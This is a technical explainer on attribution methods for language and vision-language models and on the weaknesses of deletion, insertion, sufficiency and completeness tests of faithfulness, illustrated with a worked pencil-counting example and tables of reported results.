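$\widehat{W}$ is the table of direct links divided by its largest entry. $\gamma$ can reduce the weight of longer paths, though the default of 1 leaves their weight unchanged. CAGE instead divides each row by its sum, which keeps the total credit fixed.

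In an image of an officer's cap, evidence from the cap reached the answer through several words in the reasoning, including "wearing" and "badge". The cap ranked 164th of the image's 176 patches by direct influence and 51st by the single strongest path. It ranked 2nd when VTRACE added all the paths, because many weak paths together carried substantial influence. FlashTrace follows only a limited number of hops, so it could miss some of this influence.

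The token's score then combines the path credit that reaches it from earlier tokens with the credit it sends to the target:

$$u_r = (1 + \text{In}_r)\,\text{Out}_r.$$

This rule counts some influence twice. Suppose a patch affects a word in the question with a weight of 0.5, that word affects the answer with a weight of 0.4, and there are no other links. The patch scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The word scores (1 + 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.60, which includes the same 0.20. In the paper's tests, the question came after the image, so the rule probably favoured the question's words.

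### Fixing the image's share

The third stage corrects the balance by measuring how much the response depends on each modality as a whole. VTRACE blanks out the image, then the text of the prompt, then both, and records the fall in the log-probability of the response each time. If these falls are $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$, the Shapley values for the two "players" are

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T), \qquad \phi_T = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_T + D_{IT} - D_I).$$

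Suppose the fall is 2 without the image, 5 without the text and 9 without either. The image then receives 3 and the text 6, so the image's share is one third. If the second stage gave the patches a total of 2 and the words a total of 20, VTRACE multiplies every patch's score by 5. This raises the patch total to 10 and leaves the word total at 20, and the order within each modality stays the same.

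With two players, the exact calculation takes only three extra runs. VTRACE skips the correction when either Shapley value is zero or negative, which might happen if a misleading image made the response less likely.

### How well VTRACE ranks the evidence

*Tracing the Evidence* compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six sets of visual reasoning questions, using Qwen3-VL-8B. Besides deletion tests, it used insertion tests, which start with degraded input and restore the highest-scoring parts first. With patches and words ranked together, VTRACE improved on the best competing scores by an average of 7.1 percent for insertion and 18.0 percent for deletion. With patches alone, the improvements were 6.8 and 9.3 percent.

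Most of the benefit came from indirect paths. Leaving them out reduced the average insertion score from 0.610 to 0.470. Leaving out the Shapley correction reduced it only to 0.602, and leaving out the subtraction of averages reduced it to 0.599. The Shapley correction may make a highlight look more balanced, but it evidently has a small effect on these tests.

VTRACE also led when the researchers separated correct answers from wrong ones. Higher is better for insertion and lower is better for deletion.

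| Answers | Test | Best competing method | VTRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Insertion | 0.581 | 0.626 |
| Correct | Deletion | 0.209 | 0.171 |
| Wrong | Insertion | 0.605 | 0.640 |
| Wrong | Deletion | 0.200 | 0.176 |

VTRACE's advantage on deletion fell from 18 percent for correct answers to 12 percent for wrong ones. The remaining advantage on wrong answers is encouraging for developers, who mostly need explanations when a model makes a mistake. VTRACE can still miss parts of an image that the model used but didn't clearly reflect in its written reasoning.

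### Marking the evidence in a chart

In charts and diagrams, the region that contains the answer is often only part of the evidence. *DIAGRAMS* (2026), which presents a tool for annotating such images, gives the example of a question about which states border a highlighted state on a map. Answering it requires looking at the highlighted state as well as its neighbours.

Rani, Garimella and colleagues (2025) had two annotators mark 1,000 bar and line charts for *RADAR*. They drew boxes around the regions that supported each answer, then around the regions that supported each step of the reasoning. In a question about the average attendance rate of Brazil and Yemen, for example, the first step uses Brazil's bar and the second uses Yemen's.

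Their method searches the chart for regions whose internal representation is similar to that of the text of an answer or step. They measured overlap with the annotators' boxes as the number of pixels in both sets of boxes divided by the number in at least one set. This measure is strict for small objects. A box twice as wide and twice as tall as the correct one scores only 0.25, even if it covers the whole bar.

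| Source of boxes | Answer, line | Answer, bar | Steps, line | Steps, bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompted model | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.037 | 0.039 |
| RADAR, generated reasoning | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.122 | 0.082 |
| RADAR, human-checked reasoning | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.136 | 0.197 |
| Agreement between annotators | 0.524 | 0.579 | 0.561 | 0.647 |

The prompted models were GPT-4o, GPT-4v and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old. RADAR did much better than these models but remained far below the agreement between two people. With checked reasoning, its score for the steps on bar charts more than doubled, so errors in the generated steps probably account for many of its misplaced boxes.

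Rani and colleagues also blacked out everything except a selected region and had the model answer again. They report a BERTScore of about 0.9 against the correct answers, but BERTScore measures similar wording and is a poor test of whether a number is right. The answers scored only about 0.5 on a stricter measure of similar meaning.

Models seem to have difficulty highlighting parts of a chart in large part because they are asked for coordinates. *ChartLens* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) instead detects the bars, slices and line segments first, then labels them and asks GPT-4o which labels support the answer. On real-world bar charts, this raised F1 from 7.8 percent to 64.1 percent. On pie charts, it reached 48.6 percent, compared with 11.7 percent for the best competing method.

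For line charts, Suri and colleagues measured how many of the correct points the highlights covered and how much of the chart they filled. On real-world charts, Kosmos-2, an older model, covered 87 percent of the points, but only by highlighting 41 percent of the chart. ChartLens covered 78 percent of the points with 5 percent of the chart, which makes its highlights far more useful to a reader.

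In *ChartCitor*, Goswami, Rossi and colleagues (2025) convert the chart into a table, find the cells that support the answer and map them back onto the image. They report that these citations increased users' trust, which is a benefit only when the answers are trustworthy.

These chart methods are corroborative, so if a model read the wrong bar, they might not mark it.

### Finding evidence in long documents

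*MULTATTNATTRIB* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) locates evidence in documents that mix text with images, using eight of the model's 1,536 attention heads. To choose the heads, the researchers take 90 labelled examples and replace the evidence in each with text or an image of the same size from another document. They pick the heads whose attention to that position falls most. A head that always attends to the same part of the page scores low on this test, because the replacement is in the same position as the evidence.

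The model then reads the document, question and answer once. The method cites the passage that gets the most attention from the eight heads, any image whose score is close to the highest image score, or both, depending on preset thresholds. The results below are F1 scores on 608 questions, using Qwen3-VL-30B.

| Method | Text evidence | Image evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultAttnAttrib | 0.596 | 0.776 | 0.582 |
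| Best prompting result | 0.563 | 0.617 | 0.562 |
| MAVIS | 0.764 | 0.601 | 0.544 |
| TracLLM | 0.712 | 0.373 | 0.541 |

The method is clearly better at finding images, but two other methods are much better at finding text, and its lead is small when both are needed. It takes 2.2 seconds per question, compared with 15.7 for prompting. The replacement test improves the image score, which fell to 0.712 when Tran and colleagues chose heads only by how strongly they attended to the evidence.

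That test shows that a head responds to the content of the evidence, but not that the answer depends on the head. The main evaluation also used answers supplied by the benchmark, so its scores measure how well the method finds support for a given answer, not what led the model to an answer of its own.

### What models report about their inputs

Researchers can also ask a vision-language model directly whether it needed the image or the text. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, compared such reports with the behaviour of ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They gave each model both inputs and asked what it would have answered from each one alone. Then they ran it on each input alone and checked which answers matched the one it gave with both.

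One task was to list a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. The table shows the percentage of cases in each category.

| Input that gives the same answer | According to the model | When tested |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 48.8% | 25.5% |
| Image alone | 8.3% | 16.9% |
| Either one | 28.6% | 19.6% |
| Neither one alone | 14.3% | 38.0% |

The models greatly underestimated how often their answer depended on having both inputs. Similarly, on a network-flow problem presented as both text and a diagram, their reports implied that either version alone would be enough in 88.3 percent of cases, but this was true in only 54.6 percent.

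In a second experiment, the models saw one input and predicted whether the other would change their answer. For film genres, the typical model predicted a change for 9.6 percent of films, but the answer changed for 70.1 percent. Any difference in the list of genres counted as a change, but the figure was still 62.9 percent under a looser rule. Across all models, tasks and missing inputs, answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of 80 comparisons, and in the other two no answers changed.

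The wording of the prompt explains part of the gap. It included a hint that repeating the current answer was expected if the missing input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed this hint for two models, predicted changes on the film task rose from 10.3 to 32.0 percent, still well below the actual rate. The study mostly ran models without extended reasoning, although two small models gave similar results with it.

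This means that an input missing from a model's self-reported highlights may still have affected the answer. If a model highlights only the plot summary, a reader may assume that the poster made no difference, even though removing it could change the genres. The same mistake seems likely with smaller parts of an image, though this study tested only whole inputs.

The models' reports identified where the relevant evidence was more accurately than a test that ran the model on each group of images alone. For 55 driving questions, annotators had marked which camera view supported each answer, and the researchers split the six views into two groups. When a model's report pointed to just one group, that group was correct 97.3 percent of the time, compared with 86.9 percent when the test pointed to just one.

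A model can work out from a question about a cyclist behind the car that the rear cameras matter, even if it has no record of what produced its answer. Its self-reported highlights may therefore help a reader find supporting evidence without reliably showing what the model used. When a highlight leaves out an entire image or text, the reader can check whether the model used that input by withholding it and running the model again.

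## Testing faithfulness by removing inputs

If a model relied on a sentence, removing it should make the model's original output less likely. A deletion test applies this idea by removing a whole highlight at once. Researchers use the results to decide which attribution methods are most faithful, so a flaw in the test can easily be mistaken for a difference between methods.

### Deletion and insertion

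Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, set out the usual procedure for image classifiers. They wanted a test that didn't depend on human judgement. A classifier might recognise a car partly from the road, and comparing its highlight with a box that someone drew around the car would count this against the highlight. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the $N$ inputs by attribution score, highest first.
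2. Record the probability $p_0$ of the original output with every input in place.
3. Remove the inputs one after another in that order, recording the probability $p_k$ after each removal.
4. Calculate the average height of the resulting curve:

$$\text{RISE}_{\text{del}} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{p_0 + p_N}{2} + \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} p_k\right).$$

A low score is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts with an empty or blurred input and restores the inputs in the same order, so a high score is good. Both scores are now called RISE, originally the name of Petsiuk and colleagues' highlighting method.

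In the pencil problem, total influence ranks the sentences P4, P1, P2, P3. Direct influence on the answer ranks P3, the shop's opening time, first. The other three tie, so they stay in their original order. The table shows the probability of the original R1, R2 and answer, averaged per token, as sentences are removed from the prompt. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Order of removal | Full prompt | One removed | Two removed | Three removed | All removed | Area |
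|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4, P1, P2, P3 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.2875 |
| P3, P1, P2, P4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.475 |

To interpret an area of 0.2875, we need to compare it with the average area for a random order. Suppose removing P3 never changes the probability, removing P2 alone lowers it to 0.40, and removing P2 and P4 together lowers it to 0.15. The average area over all 24 possible orders is then 0.35. Total influence does better than a random order, while direct influence does worse.

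Published methods sometimes fail this comparison too. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports insertion scores for 2,000 photographs. Gradient × input and occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time, each scored below a random order on three of four classifiers. Without the random baseline, readers would know only that these scores were low.

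*Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) compares each ranking with its reverse and reports that this makes the assessments statistically more reliable. This comparison needs only one extra curve, while a random control needs several. Reversing the total-influence order raises its area from 0.2875 to 0.4875, but reversing the direct-influence order lowers its area from 0.475 to 0.2875, a clear sign that the direct-influence order is flawed.

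### Testing the size of the scores

RISE uses only the order of the scores. A highlight that gives P4 a score of 0.9 and P3 a score of 0.01 gets the same result as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.89, provided the order is the same. Walker, Simon and colleagues, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (2024), proposed Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) to take the sizes into account. For deletion, it compares two curves:

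$$m_k = \frac{p_k - p_N}{p_0 - p_N}, \qquad d_k = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \le k} |a_i|}{\sum_i |a_i|}.$$

Here $m_k$ is the probability rescaled to run from 1 to 0, and $d_k$ is the share of the total attribution that belongs to inputs still in place. MAS is the area under $m_k + |m_k - d_k|$, with values above 1 cut back to 1. For insertion, both curves rise and the gap counts against the score, so the test subtracts it. (Pan and colleagues print the deletion formula without the "1 minus", which would penalise a perfect highlight.)

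With total-influence scores of 0.325, 0.31, 0.26 and 0.105, the pencil calculation is as follows.

| Removed so far | Nothing | P4 | P4, P1 | P4, P1, P2 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled probability $m_k$ | 1 | 0.375 | 0.063 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution remaining $d_k$ | 1 | 0.675 | 0.365 | 0.105 | 0 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.300 | 0.303 | 0.105 | 0 |

The area under $m_k$ alone is 0.23, and the gap raises it to 0.41. Direct influence scores 0.53, so the two highlights stay in the same order.

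However, the penalty on total influence seems undeserved. The sum needs all three facts, so whichever sentence is removed first causes the largest fall. To avoid the penalty, the highlight would have to give P4 62.5 percent of the credit just because it was removed first. A method that shares credit fairly between facts that work together will therefore tend to score badly on MAS.

Walker and colleagues' evidence for MAS is mostly that it is consistent. They ranked three highlighting methods on each of many images and measured how well the rankings agreed across images, where 1 is perfect agreement. Across four combinations of model and dataset, MAS deletion scored 0.50 to 0.68 and RISE deletion scored 0.12 to 0.38. But a measure that always ranked the sparsest highlight first would also be consistent. For one image of a warplane, RISE insertion ranked a speckled highlight above a cleaner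 one, and MAS reversed the order. Walker and colleagues treat the reversal as a correction because the speckled highlight looks noisy, but that is a judgement about plausibility.

The rescaling can also hide information. *FRInGe* (2026), which uses MAS on image classifiers, replaces the deletion curve with its running minimum, which removes any recovery in the probability. For text, the curve would therefore not show that a removed sentence had been misleading the model.

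### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Some highlights are just a selection of words, with no scores to rank. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets with human-marked evidence, introduced two measures for these. If $m(x)$ is the probability of the model's original prediction for input $x$, and $r$ is the highlighted part, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r).$$

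Comprehensiveness should be high, because the prediction should suffer without the highlighted text. Sufficiency should be near zero, because the highlighted text should be enough by itself. (Some later papers reverse its sign so that higher is better.)

Highlighting P1, P2 and P4 gives a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.90 = 0. Highlighting the entire prompt, including the shop hours, gives the same two scores. The measures are therefore useful only for comparing highlights of equal length, so evaluators usually fix the length in advance, for example at the top tenth of the words. DeYoung and colleagues offered both measures as a starting point and described the best way to measure faithfulness as an open question.

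### Choices that change the result

An evaluator has to choose how to remove an input. Deleting P2 leaves the "She" in P4 without a referent. Replacing P2 with padding tokens, as Pan and colleagues do, keeps the other words in their positions but gives the model symbols it rarely receives in the middle of a text. Replacing it with a neutral sentence makes the prompt read better but may add new information.

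Petsiuk and colleagues had the same difficulty with images. Restoring an oval patch onto a plain grey canvas could make a classifier predict a balloon, so they started the insertion test from a blurred image. For the deletion test they used a constant colour instead, because a good classifier could infer the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

The value used to replace deleted inputs can affect a deletion score more than the highlight being tested. Walker and colleagues compared filling deleted pixels with black and with random values. The two versions of RISE deletion ranked the same highlights very differently, with rank correlations of only 0.05 to 0.37. For MAS deletion, the correlations were 0.47 to 0.68. Results from a single replacement therefore don't show whether another would have changed which highlight ranked first. Testing two or three takes little extra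 work and helps to check this.

The size of the deleted unit also affects results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines whether an open model can stand in for a closed one by measuring how well two models agree on the effects of deleting the same text. The median agreement was 0.451 for sentences but 0.168 for single words. Models may differ more on single words, but noise can also easily obscure such small effects. With images, *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that finer, sharper maps did better on deletion tests and coarser ones did better on insertion tests, so the choice of test can favour one method over another.

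On long prompts, evaluators also remove inputs in batches. Pan and colleagues remove 5 percent of the prompt at a time, which takes about 20 runs regardless of the prompt's length. Because each batch is removed all at once, the order of inputs within it doesn't affect the result.

For multi-step reasoning, the hardest choice is which text to score after removing an input sentence. Re-scoring the original trace tests the output that the highlight explains, but the model then scores step R2 with the original R1 still in its context. The drop in the log-probability of the whole output is therefore the sum of the sentence's direct effects on R1, R2 and the answer, which isn't quite the sentence's total influence on the answer.

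This may partly explain why following influence further back helped FlashTrace's deletion scores so little. With three hops, its RISE score on MorehopQA was 0.133, slightly worse than with none. For a highlight of total influence, a second test seems worth adding, in which the model writes a new trace from the reduced prompt and we measure how often it still answers 30. That test covers the range of traces the model might write, so it can't replace the first one.

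### Unnatural inputs

Text with a tenth of its words missing doesn't look like anything people normally write, so the probability might fall because the model lost evidence it needed, or only because the text is damaged.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far this can distort the ERASER measures. They trained a detector to distinguish whole film reviews from the fragments that the tests produce, and added it to an ordinary sentiment classifier. For a whole review, the system returned the classifier's usual prediction. If the detector found only highlighted words, the system assigned the original label full confidence. If the detector found a review with those words missing, the system assigned that label zero confidence.

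| Highlighting method | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Adding the detector did not change the predictions or highlights for whole reviews, but random words scored far higher with it than any real method did without it. Few developers would build such a system by accident, but one who wanted to pass an audit could build it deliberately. More generally, a score from damaged text reflects how the model treats damaged text, and the model may not treat normal text the same way.

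One older remedy, a 2019 test by Hooker and colleagues, is to remove the top-ranked inputs from all the training and test data, retrain the model and measure its accuracy. The model has now been trained on damaged inputs, so a loss of accuracy should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliar inputs. Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is not the one that needed explaining. Retraining a large language model is also too expensive.

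Another approach scores highlights with a separate model trained on randomly masked text. Hsia and colleagues showed that highlights could get a perfect score by encoding the label. For instance, a method could highlight a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one, and the scoring model could learn to predict the label from the punctuation.

More practical remedies are to replace the removed text with plausible text and to compare the results with a control that removes the same amount at random. Random removal also damages the text, so the difference between the attribution-based and random curves is better evidence than either curve alone. The control is imperfect because removing a verb damages a sentence more than removing an adjective, whether or not the model needed the verb's meaning.

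### Facts stated twice

Repeated evidence can make a deletion test miss a serious omission. Suppose P5, "Each box has a dozen pencils", is back in the pencil prompt. One highlight sensibly ranks the sentences P4, P2, P1, P5, P3. A leave-one-out highlight gives both statements of the box size a score of zero and might rank the sentences P4, P2, P3, P1, P5. The scores below use the same invented probabilities as before.

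| Order | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| P4, P2, P1, P5, P3 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| P4, P2, P3, P1, P5 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

Deletion barely separates the explanations, because by the time either copy of the box size is removed, the model already can't do the sum without the other missing facts. Insertion separates them clearly, because the model can't do the sum until one copy is restored.

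*Making Sense of Dependence* and *Look at the Variance!* both prefer deletion because it begins with the real input and stays close to it during the early steps, which matter most. This is a fair argument for images, since a nearly blank picture is very strange. But when a prompt is made of separate sentences, a few of them are still readable on their own, and what the insertion test shows about repeated facts seems useful. An evaluator who knows which sentences repeat each other can also remove them together.

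*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of features can be both faithful and stable when the features largely duplicate one another and equally good models can differ in which ones they use.

### Methods that resemble the test

Leave-one-out, ContextCite and AttriCoT have a built-in advantage in a deletion test because they compute their scores much as the test does, by removing text and measuring the change in probability.

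In *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025) produce highlights using the same metrics that are used to judge them. Their method searches for the order of image patches that gives the best test results, then adjusts the size of each score. They report an average improvement of 12 percent over seven other methods on 12 metrics.

That result is a success if the metrics define a good explanation, but it isn't independent evidence of faithfulness. In the original pencil problem, a search over all orders would put P1 first, because removing it lowers the probability to 0.35 rather than 0.40, and the area would fall from 0.2875 to 0.275. The lower area reflects the effect of deleting sentences from this prompt, but it hardly shows that the first highlight misrepresented the model.

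The test is more informative when it changes the input differently from the method being evaluated. If a method deletes sentences, the test can replace them with other text, or remove phrases or groups of sentences that the method never tried. Comparing two removal-based methods is also safer than comparing a removal-based method with a gradient-based one, because both removal-based methods have the same advantage on the test.

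### Checking that the scores add up

The completeness identity of Integrated Gradients allows a check that requires no removal. Nguyen measured how far the scores were from adding up to the change in output between the baseline $x'$ and the real input $x$, over all the generated tokens $t$:

$$\text{residual} = \frac{\sum_t \big|\sum_i a_i^{(t)} - (f_t(x) - f_t(x'))\big|}{\sum_t |f_t(x) - f_t(x')|}.$$

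The usual remedy for a large residual is to use more steps between the baseline and the input. This didn't work reliably on OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Over 60 questions, the median residual was 56 percent with 20 steps, 121 percent with 50, and 47 percent with 200.

The router causes most of the error. As the input changes gradually from the baseline to the real text, the router switches experts and the output jumps, which gradients can't capture. If the output rises from 0 to 4 and half of that rise is a sudden jump, the scores will add up to 2, leaving a residual of 50 percent no matter how many steps the calculation uses.

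Nguyen then held the router's choices fixed at those it made for the real input. The median residual fell steadily, from 37 percent with 50 steps to 17 percent with 200, and with 200 steps it was lower than before on 57 of the 60 questions. The residual also fell with more steps for a diffusion language model that replays its earlier choices during the calculation, reaching 13 percent with 2,048. However, fixing the router means that, near the baseline, the calculation describes a model that uses experts the real one wouldn't have chosen.

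The original scores still passed a deletion test. With the router free to switch, their ranking beat random orders for 91 percent of the generated tokens on deletion and 78 percent on insertion. The size of the residual was only weakly correlated with how well a ranking did (−0.26 and −0.22). Nguyen concludes that judging these scores by completeness would reject rankings that the deletion test shows to be correct, though "correct" is too strong for rankings that beat five random orders. The two checks do measure different things, because a highlight can put the inputs in a useful order even when its numbers don't add up. A reader who sees only colours may not need the numbers.

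### Tests that change the reasoning

Another difficulty arises when the test alters a step of the model's reasoning rather than a sentence in the prompt, because the model may detect the change.

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, studied gpt-oss-20b as it added three-digit numbers one part at a time. For 111 + 435, the trace contains "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". The researchers changed the second 511 to 611. If the model relies on the written number, it should continue with 641, but if it gets the sum from elsewhere, it should still write 541.

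Across five kinds of step, the model followed the altered number 39.3 percent of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it gave the original answer about half the time. The obvious interpretation is that the written steps mostly do not determine its answer.

Further experiments cast doubt on that interpretation. For one of the addition steps, Kang and colleagues recorded the model's attention weights on other, unaltered sums, then made the model use those weights while processing the altered sum. The table shows how often the model then followed the altered number.

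| Attention weights | Followed the altered number |
|---|---|
| The model's own, free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Copied from other altered traces | 14.7% |
| Copied from unaltered traces | 73.3% |

The middle row is a control showing that copying attention weights alone doesn't make the model follow the altered number. The model seems to rely on the written number under normal conditions and to use other information when that number is wrong. Consistent with this, alterations made inside the network at layers 5 to 19 usually changed the sum, while earlier ones usually didn't, presumably because the model could still correct for them.

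The researchers read 60 traces in which the model could continue freely. The model openly corrected the error in 44 of them. In another 14, it reached the right answer by inventing an unnecessary step or ignoring its own working. In the other two, the error led it to a wrong answer.

A test that alters one step can therefore greatly underestimate how much the model normally uses it. The experiment covers one model on sums it can probably do without writing out steps, so the effect may be smaller on harder problems, where the model has fewer ways to recover. Copying attention could also exaggerate reliance by forcing the model to read a number it would sometimes have skipped. Still, if changing the 36 in the pencil trace leaves the answer at 30, that is weak evidence that the model ignored the 36, while a change in the answer to 40 is much better evidence that the model used it.

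Deleting P1 from the prompt may have a similar effect. R1 still contains a 12, which now has no source, and the model may rely less than usual on the rest of the trace. An evaluator with access to the weights could check for this by copying attention, as Kang and colleagues did.

### What some scores can never reveal

Even an accurately computed highlight may not answer the reader's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a large family of methods and the common question of how the output would change if one feature were slightly different.

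Suppose a user has two rival hypotheses about how the output depends on feature $j$ while it stays within a distance $\delta$ of its present value $x_j$. The user chooses between them by looking only at the attribution scores. The theorem has four conditions:

- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
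- The feature varies continuously over an interval wider than the neighbourhood, and the baseline gives some probability to the part of that interval outside the neighbourhood.
- The possible models include every function that matches either hypothesis inside the neighbourhood and consists of two linear pieces outside it.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, meet the first two conditions. Neural networks of moderate size generally meet the last. Under these conditions, every rule for choosing between the hypotheses satisfies

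$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of accepting the second when it is true. Both are calculated for the least favourable model that fits the relevant hypothesis. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

A score that satisfies completeness doesn't show how the output responds to small changes in a feature. For example, a model might have one feature, with a baseline of 0 and a present value of 2. One possible function rises steadily from 0 to 1 over that range. Another rises from 0 to 2 when the feature is 1, then falls to 1 when the feature is 2. Completeness requires a score of 1 in both cases, because both outputs end up 1 higher than at the baseline. Yet a small increase in the feature from its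 present value raises the output of the first function and lowers that of the second. Similarly, a score of zero doesn't show that the output is insensitive to a feature.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't rule out that these methods work on some models, and it doesn't apply when the user knows, for example, that the model is linear. It also doesn't cover methods that aren't complete, such as the plain gradient, which answers the question correctly for small enough changes. But when Bilodeau and colleagues tested SHAP and Integrated Gradients on eight standard datasets of tables and images, both were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient sometimes did much better on tables but not on images.

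Nguyen correctly points out that the theorem doesn't apply to Integrated Gradients on a mixture-of-experts model, because the method isn't complete there. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that the method fails on such a model, but this gives users no reason to expect it to work.

The theorem also doesn't directly cover tests that delete whole sentences. Each sentence is either present or absent, so it has only two values, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect their proof to extend only to features with more than a few values. The theorem matters when someone uses a passed deletion test to draw conclusions about changes other than deletion.

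Their reply to their own theorem is to decide exactly what the user wants to know and test that directly. Suppose the question is whether the output ever moves by more than $\varepsilon$ as one feature varies within $\delta$, and the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature. Trying $n$ random values never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

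$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five runs of the model detect the effect 92 percent of the time. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features can change together, reaching about 20,000 for ten features.

For many questions about reasoning, the direct test takes much less work than that. To find out whether the pencil model would answer 54 if Ana bought five boxes, a reader can change the number in P2 and run the model again.

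## Checking highlights against known evidence

Another kind of test leaves the prompt intact, unlike a deletion test. It uses a task whose necessary inputs researchers already know, because they planted them or annotators marked them. In the pencil problem, the necessary inputs are P1, P2 and P4, so a good highlight of total influence should rank all three above the shop's opening time.

### Facts hidden in long text

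Pan and colleagues tested FlashTrace on RULER, a benchmark for models that read long texts. In RULER's retrieval tasks, the prompt is essay text with a few sentences hidden in it, each giving a "magic number" for some word. The model has to report several of these numbers. The variable-tracking tasks use puzzles like the chain of assignments described earlier, and the model needs every assignment in the chain.

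They measured *recovery rate*, the share of the necessary tokens that a highlight ranks near the top. If $G$ is the set of necessary tokens and $T$ is the tenth of the prompt's tokens with the highest scores, then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{|T \cap G|}{|G|}.$$

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which 40 are necessary. If the 100 highest-ranked tokens include 30 of them, recovery is 0.75. A random ranking would average 0.10.

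| Task | Sentence removal | AttnLRP | Information flow routes | FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers to retrieve | 0.391 | 0.215 | 0.471 | 0.483 |
| Four numbers | 0.090 | 0.204 | 0.328 | 0.413 |
| Eight numbers | 0.010 | 0.076 | 0.012 | 0.075 |
| Two-link chains, three in parallel | 0.060 | 0.212 | 0.136 | 0.698 |
| One four-link chain | 0.027 | 0.229 | 0.253 | 0.755 |
| One ten-link chain | 0.011 | 0.173 | 0.155 | 0.514 |

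FlashTrace was only slightly better than information flow routes at finding two hidden numbers, but about three to five times as good on the chains. If its advantage comes from following influence back through the model's reasoning, we would expect this pattern. This result is stronger evidence for tracing than the deletion tests gave, although Pan and colleagues measured the extra hop's contribution only with deletion tests.

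Sentence removal did worse than a random ranking on every chain. Its score was 0.011, while a random ranking would score about 0.10, which suggests that other text, perhaps the question or the instructions, consistently filled the top tenth of the ranking. The method also gave every token in a sentence the same score, so a few long sentences could fill the whole top tenth.

Pan and colleagues write that the competing methods get worse as the context grows. However, every prompt in this comparison had 1,024 tokens, and the number of facts to find grew instead.

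On the four-link chain, recovery and deletion scores rank the two methods differently. Information flow routes recovered a third as much of the chain as FlashTrace but did slightly better on both deletion scores (0.102 against 0.110 on RISE, and 0.148 against 0.166 on MAS). This may be because removing a single assignment already breaks the chain, so finding the others barely improves a deletion score. Recovery seems the better measure here because the answer depends on every assignment.

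### Unrelated sentences in maths problems

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on school maths problems of at least three sentences. They inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." among the original sentences and asked which parts of the prompt explained the model's last line. Their measure, *attribution coverage*, is the fraction of the necessary sentences that receive roughly an equal share of the credit. If $a_j$ is the score of sentence $j$, and $G$ is now the set of necessary sentences, a sentence counts as covered when

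$$\frac{1}{2|G|} \;\le\; \frac{a_j}{\sum_i a_i} \;\le\; \frac{3}{2|G|}.$$

CAGE had higher coverage than direct scores in 17 of 20 comparisons, one for each pairing of five scoring methods with four models. The table shows results for the two larger models, where all three losses occurred.

| Scoring method | Llama 3 8B, direct | Llama 3 8B, CAGE | Qwen 3 8B, direct | Qwen 3 8B, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
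| Integrated Gradients | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.582 | 0.580 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.406 | 0.399 |
| Context length probing | 0.441 | 0.502 | 0.423 | 0.446 |
| ReAGent | 0.309 | 0.472 | 0.250 | 0.436 |
| Sentence removal | 0.262 | 0.437 | 0.230 | 0.425 |

The losses are all smaller than 0.01, well within the noise for 250 examples. The gains for ReAGent and sentence removal are far too large to be noise, but it is less clear that the explanations are better.

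The pencil problem, which has three necessary sentences, shows why. Each of these sentences counts as covered if it gets between 0.167 and 0.5 of the credit. The table compares coverage with a simple version of recovery, which counts how many necessary sentences are among the three with the most credit. If sentences tie, the one that comes first in the prompt ranks higher.

| Highlight | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | Coverage | Recovery in top three |
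|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct influence, rescaled | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
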